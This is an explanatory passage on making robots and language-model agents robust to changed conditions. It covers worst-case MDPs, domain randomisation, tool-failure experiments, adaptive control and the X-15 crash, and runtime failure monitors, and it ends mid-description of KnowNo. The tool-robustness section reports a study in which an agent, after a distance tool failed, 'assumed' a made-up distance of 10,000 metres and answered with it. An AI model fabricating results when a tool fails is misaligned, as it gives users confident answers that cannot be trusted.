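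The people who deploy the robot then have to decide in advance how much risk to accept. If crossing saves 8 minutes and a collapse counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes, crossing is worthwhile only if the probability of collapse is below 0.0008. Past success is weak evidence that the probability is that low. After n crossings without a collapse, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability is about 3/n, so it would take around 3,750 safe crossings to show that the risk is acceptable, and the bridge would have to stay the same throughout. An inspection for cracks, or a weight limit well below what the bridge should bear, gives better protection than anything the robot could learn by crossing.

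## Preparing a system for change before deployment

Inspections and weight limits protect a robot against hazards already identified. Engineers can also prepare one strategy for many environments before they know which the system will meet. They can pick the strategy that does best under the worst conditions they consider possible, or train the system in thousands of varied simulations, hoping that the real environment will resemble some of them.

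### Designing for the worst case

An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities, P. In a *robust* Markov decision process, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, the designer supplies a whole set U of possible transition probabilities, known as the uncertainty set. The standard objective is

max_π min_{P ∈ U} J_P(π),

where J_P(π) is the expected return of strategy π, meaning its discounted sum of rewards, when the environment follows P. For each strategy, the designer finds the environment in which it earns least, and then chooses the strategy whose lowest return is highest.

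Suppose a courier robot must pick one speed for the whole day and cannot measure how slippery the pavement is. Its return is the number of parcels it delivers, minus a penalty for falls.

| Speed | Dry | Wet | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Medium | 32 | 26 | 5 |
| Slow | 20 | 19 | 16 |

If the designers allow for two environments, dry and wet, the lowest returns are 10, 26 and 19, so the robust choice is medium. The robot then earns 32 instead of 40 on a dry day, but its lowest return rises from 10 to 26. If the designers add ice to the set, the lowest returns become −30, 5 and 16, and the robust choice is slow. The robot then earns at least 16 in all three environments, but on a dry day it earns half of what it could.

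This objective does not depend on how likely each environment is, so most of the judgement in worst-case design goes into choosing the set of environments. On days without ice, medium speed beats fast on average only if more than one day in three is wet. If ice comes once in ten years, moving slowly every day is hard to justify, and a designer might reasonably leave ice out of the set and keep the robot indoors when it freezes.

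Another option is to minimise the largest regret. The best possible returns are 40 in the dry, 26 in the wet and 16 on ice, so the largest regret is 46 for fast, 11 for medium and 20 for slow. This rule picks medium even with ice in the set, because regret also includes the return the robot gives up on good days.

A realistic problem has too many strategies to compare one by one. Designers therefore usually assume *rectangularity*, which in its simplest form means that the environment can take its worst form separately for every state and action. A computer can then work out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it:

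V(s) = max_a min_{P ∈ U} [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

If the set is also convex, the time needed to find an optimal robust strategy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

Rectangularity can greatly exaggerate the danger. Suppose a cleaner can wet only one of ten corridors at a time, and a wet corridor delays the robot by 5 minutes. The robot would lose at most 5 minutes on a route through all ten, but a rectangular set allows all ten to be wet at once, so the robot plans for a 50-minute delay. Researchers have therefore devised narrower sets. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses one family that ties the probabilities in different states to shared factors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field,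 also covers a "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how many things can go wrong.

The shape of the uncertainty set affects how much a robust strategy seems to gain. In a numerical example in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a strategy designed for the expected conditions had a worst-case return of 31.51 under a rectangular set, and the robust strategy raised this to 38.69. Under a set with linked probabilities, the robust strategy raised the worst-case return from 35.63 to 36.56. According to the paper, the larger gain may come with lower returns in other possible environments.

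### Training in randomly varied simulations

Nobody can write down a useful uncertainty set for the fingers of a robot hand, where the outcome depends on hundreds of small contacts. *Domain randomisation* replaces the set with a simulator that randomly varies settings such as friction and weight. Training maximises the average return over these random draws, so it does not guarantee good performance on the worst draw.

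The procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers build a simulator and adjust it to match measurements from the real machine.
2. They choose which settings to vary. For a robot hand these include the size of objects, friction, gravity, the delay between a command and the movement, slack in the motors and noise in the sensors. For its cameras they include lighting, camera angle, surface materials and background.
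3. They give each setting a range.
4. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws a value for every setting. The policy attempts the task, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward.
5. The engineers run the finished policy on the real machine.

Choosing the ranges for the simulation settings is difficult. If they are too narrow, the real machine falls outside them, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy may never succeed often enough to learn. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to set the ranges automatically. Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real machine. From time to time, the algorithm fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random from their own ranges and records how well the policy performs. The edge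 moves outwards if the average result is above an upper threshold, and back if it is below a lower one. Each edge moves separately, so the range for friction might extend much further towards slippery than towards sticky.

A policy without a memory can only learn a compromise that works tolerably across the ranges, like the courier's medium speed, but one with a memory can use its first few movements to judge which conditions it is in and act accordingly. The random settings are then the hidden variable in Ghosh's account of uncertainty about the environment. OpenAI gave its policy a memory for this reason. The researchers hypothesised that a network would learn to adjust during use if the training environments were too varied for it to memorise a solution to each. Some later methods, such as Rapid Motor Adaptation for walking robots, train a separate component to make this adjustment.

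### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, on roughly 13,000 years of experience. Ordinary software worked out which faces of a Rubik's Cube to turn, and the learned policy had to turn them and reposition the cube without dropping it.

Training with randomisation made the hand's vision system slightly less accurate in simulation, but only the version trained this way worked on real images. Its average error in judging the cube's orientation was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images. Without randomisation, the error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images.

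The most detailed results for the policy come from an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. OpenAI ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
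| Automatic ranges, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies with broader ranges also trained for longer, so most of these rows do not isolate the effect of breadth. The fairest comparison is between the policy with hand-set ranges and the one with large automatic ranges, which trained for the same time with the same learning settings. Their scores in simulation were nearly equal, but the policy with broader ranges did about five times as well on the real hand.

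OpenAI also re-ran a policy from an earlier project, which had once averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but now averaged 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues attributed the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulator since then. The earlier project had also used domain randomisation, but people had tuned the ranges by hand to suit the equipment of the time, and the later changes were enough to undo most of the benefit.

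The hand solved the cube in about 60% of attempts with easier scrambles and 20% with the hardest. The researchers then disturbed it in ways they had never simulated, such as putting a rubber glove on it, tying fingers together and nudging the cube with a plush giraffe. It could still perform most of the turns, but less well than usual. This is encouraging evidence that the policy had learned more than a list of simulated conditions. However, the glove and the nudge were similar to conditions in training, which had varied friction and applied random forces.

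Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentRobustBench* that domain randomisation, which trains a policy across varied simulator settings, is still a standard response in robotics to the gap between training and use. They describe two ways of updating the ranges of these settings during training. One is to widen them as the policy improves, as OpenAI did. The other is to run the policy on the real machine and use the results to correct the simulator.

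### The same idea for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling *tools*, which are programs that look up a record, book a flight or run a calculation. Its environment changes when somebody renames a tool, a service goes down or a tool returns its results in a new format. Developers can vary these conditions during training, much as they vary friction in a simulator.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from such changes in a test setting called OpenAgent. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked examples, and another by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers in the right format. The researchers then changed the users' queries, the available tools, the tools' outputs or the whole subject. The table gives the percentage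 of correct answers. Where the researchers altered three tools one at a time, it gives the average of the three results.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| A tool keeps its name, but its description now rules out the old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| A tool returns nothing, though another would work | 55.2 | 62.5 |
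| A tool fails and its error message names a replacement | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tools depend on one another in a different order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Questions concern medical services instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning coped well when an error message included instructions, but much less well when a tool returned nothing. It also lost 30 points when irrelevant text surrounded the request, far more than the supervised agent lost, so it wasn't more robust in every respect.

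The supervised agent's difficulty resembles that of the robot that learned to follow a pavement from a driver who never drifted. The agent's examples contained only successful tool calls, so none showed how to change course after a failure. It often treated an error message as a normal result. The other agent usually noticed errors but had never earned a reward for declining to answer. In one case, when the distance tool failed and there was no substitute, it acknowledged the failure and then "assumed" a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues repeated part of the study with a live driving-distance service and saw the same patterns.

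Lv and colleagues' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, replaces 30% of the supervised examples with altered ones. Some contain an unexpected reply followed by the right correction, some contain a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some have reworded tool names and descriptions. They also trained agents on each type of alteration alone and tested them on some of the most challenging tasks. The two middle columns show the loss of accuracy relative to the unchanged environment.

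| Alterations in training | Loss when a familiar tool has a new use | Loss when a tool names its replacement | Refusals when the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 99.6% |

Practice with each type of alteration mainly repaired the weakness it resembled, but it also helped somewhat with others. For example, practice with unexpected replies reduced the loss from a misleading tool name by 20 points. Agents learned to refuse, however, almost perfectly from examples of refusal and hardly at all from anything else.

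*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) presents NoisyAgent, a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model agent under varied conditions. A second language model disturbs the training tasks. It makes simulated users vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details, and it makes tools return errors or replies that are cut short, misleading or padded. The agent attempts each task 64 times, with disturbances in at most half of the attempts. The algorithm compares disturbed attempts only with one another, so that an attempt doesn't score badly just because its conditions were harder. When the success rate in disturbed attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate in clean ones, the disturbances become more frequent and more severe.

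The researchers compared NoisyAgent, which builds on the reinforcement-learning algorithm GSPO, with GSPO and two other standard algorithms trained without added noise, using models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. In noisy tests across six customer-service and booking domains, NoisyAgent beat GSPO by 1 to 7 percentage points. On food-delivery tasks, the smaller model's success rate rose from 16.0% to 21.5%. The improvement depended on how the noise was added during training. When the researchers disturbed every training attempt, success on the same tasks fell to 13.3%, below the 16.0% achieved by training without noise.

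NoisyAgent also scored 0.5 to 3 points higher than GSPO in tests without noise. The courier's protection worsened its performance on dry days because the courier could not tell dry pavement from wet. An agent that receives an error message can tell that something is wrong, so it can be cautious only then.

### Changes that nobody thought of

All these methods are limited because designers can vary only what they think of. A robust strategy offers no guarantee outside its uncertainty set, and a simulator that varies friction will not simulate a missing finger unless designers add one. Tests often omit the same changes that training does. NoisyAgent uses noise from users and tools in both training and testing, so its gains are weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change.

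Designers can find failures they would not have imagined by collecting ones that have already happened. Zhou and colleagues tied each of the 22 disturbances in their benchmark to a bug report from a widely used agent framework or to a published study. Such a list still contains only past failures. A more ambitious idea, which goes back to OpenAI's hypothesis about memory, is that training on broad variation teaches a system to notice and recover from problems in general. If so, training on some kinds of change should also help with kinds the designers left out.

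Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on some kinds of disturbance helps an agent handle others. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on typing errors, reworded requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but deliberately left out errors that occur while a tool is running. In the test, the first tool call failed with a timeout, a server fault or a similar error, and the agent had another turn. A model trained only on clean data lost 31.5 percentage points of accuracy under these errors. The model with varied training lost 23.1 points, about 27% less.

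The agent's mistakes suggest why. Out of 1,194 trials, it gave up without another call in about 240, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. The agent had become more persistent, but there was little sign that it had become better at working out what was wrong. Persistence suited this test because the errors were temporary and the right call on the next turn earned full marks, but it would not help if a tool were permanently unavailable.

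In a further experiment, the researchers left misleading tool descriptions out of the training and then tested on them. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included such descriptions. Training on other kinds of variation therefore brought a little over a third of the benefit of training on the change itself. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the proportions would be similar for larger models. They found that, without the varied training, models of up to 32 billion parameters were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

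Recovery skills also transfer only weakly between domains. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) subjected seven models to tool failures in ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recover from tool failures in retail customer service. Some training tasks could be solved by retrying, others required a different tool, and the rest could not be solved. The model's success rate on new retail tasks with failures rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. The gain was 2.7 points on airline tasks with the same types of failure and 1.5 points on a general tool-use benchmark, and there was no clear gain in telecoms.

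Written guidance helped more than this training. When the untrained model received notes on which tools could replace which, when to retry and how often recovery had worked before, its success rate on the retail tasks rose by 16.8 percentage points, to 36.9%. The notes also drew on the results of earlier test tasks. Much of what an agent needs after a failure is knowledge specific to its environment. Practice on retail tasks can teach it to look for an alternative, but not which airline tool can replace one that has failed.

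## Adjusting the strategy during operation

A system can learn some things about a change only after it happens, from the results of its own actions. To use this information, it needs to repeatedly predict what an action will do, compare the prediction with the outcome, infer what could explain the difference, update its model or strategy, and check whether its next prediction is better. The next section covers detection thresholds, which determine how large a difference should trigger an update.

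Suppose a parcel robot drives at 2 metres per second and must always be able to stop within half a metre. Its braking distance is about v²/(20f) metres, where v is its speed and f is the friction coefficient of the floor. The robot's software uses f = 0.4, which gives exactly half a metre. One morning the robot takes 0.8 metres to stop. If a wet floor is the cause, f has fallen to 0.25, and the robot must slow down to 1.58 metres per second to stop within half a metre.

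However, brakes that respond 0.15 seconds late would also have caused a 0.8-metre stop. The robot can distinguish the two causes by measuring the distance of its next stop. At the new speed, it should need 0.50 metres on a wet floor but 0.55 metres with late brakes. If the brakes are the cause and the robot skips this check, it will keep driving slightly too fast.

### Where the update happens

The robot in this example updates only its friction estimate. Its strategy already takes that estimate as an input, so the strategy itself stays the same. Estimating a hidden variable like this is fast, and the robot can raise the estimate again when the floor dries. But this works only for changes that the variable can represent, so a friction estimate would not help the robot deal with a locked door.

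A system can also store new information in a memory that its strategy uses. For a language-model agent, this memory can be its *context*, the text it has received and produced so far, so an error message from one tool call can affect the next. A memory can hold facts that have no predefined variable, such as "the east door is locked on Fridays". The retail agent in the previous section gained more from notes of this kind than from extra training. However, a wrong or outdated note can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

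The third possibility is to change the *weights*, the numbers a neural network learns during training. This can produce behaviour that was not in the original strategy, but it usually takes much more data. It is also harder to undo, because each weight affects many behaviours at once.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a hidden variable to help a four-legged robot walk over unfamiliar ground without a camera. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains two networks in simulation, one to walk and one to estimate the conditions.

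The first phase gives the walking network information that a real robot would not have. The simulator knows 17 numbers about the environment, e, which include the load, the friction, the height of the ground and the strength of each of the 12 motors. A small network μ compresses them into eight numbers, z = μ(e). The base policy π then chooses the next joint positions from the robot's current state x, its previous action and z:

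aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ).

Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z comes to represent whatever about the environment affects how the robot should walk.

The second phase trains an adaptation module, φ, to estimate z without access to e. Its input is the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The same command moves a leg differently on ice or under a heavy load, so this history reflects the conditions. The simulator can calculate the true z, and training minimises the squared difference between that value and φ's estimate. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data while the robot walked using φ's estimates, which were poor at first, so the data included the system's own mistakes, as with DAgger.

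On the real robot, the estimator φ updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy π chooses 100 actions a second, with no change to the weights of either. In one test, the researchers wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily plastic sheet. When the robot began to slip, the estimate shifted and the robot regained a regular gait. The estimate stayed at its new level because the floor was still slippery. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs.

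The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, went down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%. It had not trained on stairs or sinking ground. It carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the maximum load in training was 6 kilograms. The tests were small, with five trials per condition indoors.

A larger comparison in simulation used slightly wider ranges than the training and changed the conditions repeatedly during each run.

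| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation only | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 physical values instead of z | 56.5% |
| Base policy with the adaptation module off | 52.1% |
| Optimises z through trial runs in the new conditions | 41.7% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation closed about 80% of the performance gap between domain randomisation and perfect knowledge of z. The method that relied on trial runs did worst because the conditions changed faster than it could adapt. Estimating the physical values also worked poorly. Different combinations of these values can have the same effect on the robot's motion, so the robot often cannot tell them apart, though it doesn't need to if they call for the same action.

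### Later robots

People can inspect physical estimates, which is an advantage that success rates don't show. For this reason, *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) used them in its real-world tests, where a four-legged robot had to cope with severely restricted joints in one leg or an extra load of up to 5 kilograms. Over ten trials in the hardest conditions, the robot stayed stable for longer and travelled further than without adaptation, though it still fell occasionally.

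Other researchers update the policy's weights. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) collected about 30 minutes of data from a real legged robot in each new condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrained the walking policy inside that model. The original policy failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load and every trial on oil. The retrained policy succeeded in four out of five trials with the load and all five on oil. The improvement is clear, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. A robot that succeeds 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty.

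Half an hour is a long time to collect data with a robot that keeps falling over. Kumar and colleagues thought that even three to five minutes could be impractical, because a robot with a poor policy can seriously damage itself in that time. *SHOES* (2026) adapts a legged robot to wearing shoes. The robot explores within an area that the user sets, but after a fall a person has to stand it up and restart the training. The researchers therefore consider the method impractical for shoes that cause frequent falls.

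A system can reduce this risk by choosing among behaviours it already has. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) describes a legged robot that has a set of gaits and predictions of how well each will work over repeated use. After damage to a leg, the robot tries promising gaits briefly, starting each trial from wherever the last one left it. Each trial changes the robot's position and speed, so a gait that does well in a short trial may do worse when it runs on its own. The method therefore selects for performance over continued use. It improved the final choice of gait for all three classes of damage in the study.

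### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Balloch trains an agent until its performance stops improving, changes the environment without warning, and lets the agent continue learning. His measures separate several aspects of the recovery:

- *Resilience* is the difference between the agent's best performance before the change and its performance afterwards without any adaptation.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is how well it does after a single full attempt at the changed task.
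- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps it needs to reach 95% of maximum performance on the changed task.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the level at which it finally settles.

The agent that adapts fastest may not be the one that performs best in the end. Suppose that after a change one delivery robot fails 100 deliveries and then succeeds 70% of the time, while another fails 1,000 and then succeeds 95% of the time. The second robot completes more deliveries in total only if the new conditions last for more than 3,520 attempts. Balloch also uses a combined score, the average of the agent's final reward before the change and its mean reward during recovery. This prevents an agent from looking adaptable merely because it had learned little before the change.

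He compared eleven versions of one reinforcement learning algorithm, ten of which had an added exploration method. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, that four of them took to recover.

| Exploration method | A different key opens the door | Safe lava becomes deadly | A simulated walker's thighs get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| Random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
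| Reward for visiting varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| Reward for unpredictable results of its own actions | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

Random noise and deliberate variety generally helped most, although variety did not help the walker. Balloch suggests that the last method did poorly because it focuses on changes the agent causes, and the agent did not cause these changes. The averages leave out runs that never recovered, and results varied widely between runs. Even the fastest agents needed around 900,000 steps in a small grid world, far more than the limited experience Langley's problem statement allows.

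Agents can also fail to take advantage of changes that make a task easier. In one test, deadly lava became safe and opened a shorter route, but agents with noisy weights often kept taking the longer one. Balloch suggests this may be because their performance had not dropped, so nothing prompted them to explore more. A method that combined randomness with explicit variety did best on this test.

### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

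Training a network on new data can change weights that support skills it still needs. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A robot that learned to walk on ice and then trained all summer on dry pavement may fall when the ice returns. Because conditions often recur, a system that adapts well to each change can still perform badly over a whole year.

Some old knowledge becomes wrong when the environment changes, so Balloch tries to separate the knowledge that has to change from the rest. His WorldCloner system describes the environment as a set of explicit rules, so a new rule about which key opens a door can leave the rules about walls intact. The evidence that WorldCloner adapts quickly is mixed. Dreamer, which models the environment with a neural network, recovered sooner when the key changed, but it never found the shortcut that WorldCloner found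 when the lava became safe.

*SHOES* limits changes in another way, by freezing the original policy and training only small modules added to it. The modules initially have no effect, so the robot starts with its original behaviour, and an engineer could recover the old policy by removing them.

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, since a network could remember its old tasks perfectly and still be unable to learn the next one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that networks trained with standard methods gradually became no better at learning than a shallow network. Their remedy continually resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

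### The X-15-3 crash

Adaptation can make a machine unstable even when it adjusts only a few numbers. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect, then returned to dense air, where they had a strong one. The right *gain* (how far the surfaces move in response to a given error) therefore changed greatly during a flight.

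The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set the gain automatically. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign of approaching instability, and then lowered it enough to keep the oscillation small. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports clear benefits over 65 flights. The designers did not need precise knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the controller damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry than the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft.

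But the method depended on detecting those small oscillations. A large command from the pilot could push the electronics to their limit and mask them, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Pitch and roll also shared control surfaces, so a pitch command could leave no movement available for roll. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to about 260,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to produce electrical arcs, which disturbed the aircraft's electronics for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, but ground control kept assuring him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways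 and went into a spin. About half a minute later, it came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues conclude that an electrical disturbance started the accident and that forces from the adaptive controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They also think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The pilot, Adams, should have switched off the controller, the MH-96, when he took manual control, which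 would probably have prevented the oscillations. The evidence indicates that he forgot while under an extremely high workload.

NASA (2015) also draws a lesson about testing. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so engineers assumed it would be safe everywhere. At high altitude, its high-voltage motor arced in the thin air. The adaptive controller was meant to handle changing flight conditions, but nobody had designed it to handle arcing in thin air.

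In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The modern controller accounts for the limits on how far the surfaces can move. It subtracts the error those limits cause and adapts only to the remaining error, so it does not keep increasing a command that the surfaces cannot follow.

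Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with a modern controller, which goes further than their evidence. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking or his recovery from the spin, and a better controller would not have repaired his instruments or changed what ground control told him. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the MH-96's instability was a flaw in that design and not an unavoidable result of adaptation.

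NASA later chose a more restricted form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller does most of the steering, and an adaptive part increases the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its course and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated normal and extreme rocket flights.

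### Approving a system that will change

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Suppose a program that reads medical scans makes 20 errors on 1,000 test cases, and an updated version makes 10. Those 10 could still all be on cases that the old version got right, perhaps all from one group of patients. If the program keeps learning after approval, the version in use may make errors that the version the regulator assessed did not.

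How thoroughly engineers can test an adaptive system in advance depends on what the system updates. If only a hidden variable changes, they can test the system across the variable's whole range, although the X-15 shows that they must also test how adaptation interacts with the hardware. If the weights change, engineers cannot test the future versions in advance because those versions do not exist yet. An agent that updates only its memory falls in between, because its weights stay fixed but it could write too many different notes to test them all.

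The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, lets manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the December 2024 version of the plan sets out the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

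The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* as final guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers can make the changes a plan covers without a new marketing application for each one, though some modifications still require one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

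A manufacturer might plan to retrain its program on images from newer scanners and release the result only if it passes a specified test. Testing before release suits software that changes every few months, but it would be too slow for a robot that has half a second to adjust to ice. A plan also covers only the modifications the manufacturer foresaw, so an unexpected change in patients or equipment may still require a new regulatory application while the old version remains in use.

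## Recognising unfamiliar conditions, asking for help and stopping safely

A system that has not yet adapted to a change can still avoid harm if it recognises that something is wrong and then asks a person for help or stops.

### Signs that conditions have changed

A monitor can compare a system's current observations with those from earlier successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the researchers train the other to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs then differ more for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones, so the size of the difference measures how unusual an observation is.

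An unusual input can be harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright. On average it coped well with a different mass, but it tended to do worse under stronger gravity. A monitor that stopped the cart at every unusual movement would often have stopped it unnecessarily.

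Disagreement among models, or among one model's outputs, is another sign that conditions are unfamiliar. Engineers can train several models on the same data and give them all the same observation. The models usually agree on familiar cases because they learned the same answer from the data, but nothing in the data makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. Another method needs less computation because it compares several possible actions from a single model. These actions can differ for good reasons, since a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, so Römer and colleagues measure whether the actions fall into a few clear groups and ignore how far apart the groups are. The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead compares each plan with the one before it, because a robot that keeps switching plans may collide with something. None of these checks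 detects a mistake that all the models or plans share.

Outcomes that contradict predictions are more direct evidence, as when the parcel robot took 0.8 metres to stop instead of 0.5. *Progress Probes* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot arms that follow instructions in everyday language. Its monitor estimates how much of the task remains from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the robot's neural network. If a task normally takes 40 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 30. If the monitor estimates that 60% remains, the robot is 35 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm once this gap exceeds a threshold. But this evidence arrives only after the robot has acted, and some failures barely affect the estimate. The monitor did poorly when a robot poured coffee beans, perhaps because a few spilled beans take up little of the camera image.

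### Missed changes and false alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but leaves more real failures undetected. Römer and colleagues combined their measures of unusual observations and uncertain actions in several ways and tested the combinations on five robot tasks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
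| Either measure is high | 100% | 95% |
| Both measures are high | 91% | 35% |
| Both are high, with stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% |

The stricter thresholds also delayed the average alarm from 30% to 47% of the maximum run length, which leaves less time to intervene.

How useful these rates are depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 10 would fail. A monitor with the rates in the middle row catches about 9 of the 10, but it also flags 35% of the 990 successful deliveries, or about 347. Only about one alarm in 39 signals a real failure. If each alarm takes a person 2 minutes to check, staff spend about 78 minutes checking alarms for each failure the monitor catches.

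If half the deliveries would fail, the same monitor raises 455 real alarms and 175 false ones, so 72% of its alarms are real. Researchers often test monitors on sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, which can make a monitor look far more useful than it would be in service. When only 1% of deliveries would fail, at least half the alarms are real only if the monitor flags no more than about 0.9% of successful deliveries.

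### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing such a threshold. Suppose engineers record the highest alarm score in each of 99 successful runs that they did not use in training. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 90th. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

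The guarantee of false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs holds however good or bad the monitor is. Even a useless monitor that produced random scores would meet it. The guarantee does not limit the number of missed failures, because the engineers calibrated the threshold only on successful runs.

The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Independent runs under unchanging conditions satisfy this. If the floor is dry for the first 99 runs and wet for the last, the last run differs systematically from the others and the argument fails.

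### KnowNo: deciding when to ask

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In their system, KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's actions. The robot might need to ask for help, for example, if somebody tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

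1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter, such as 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one.
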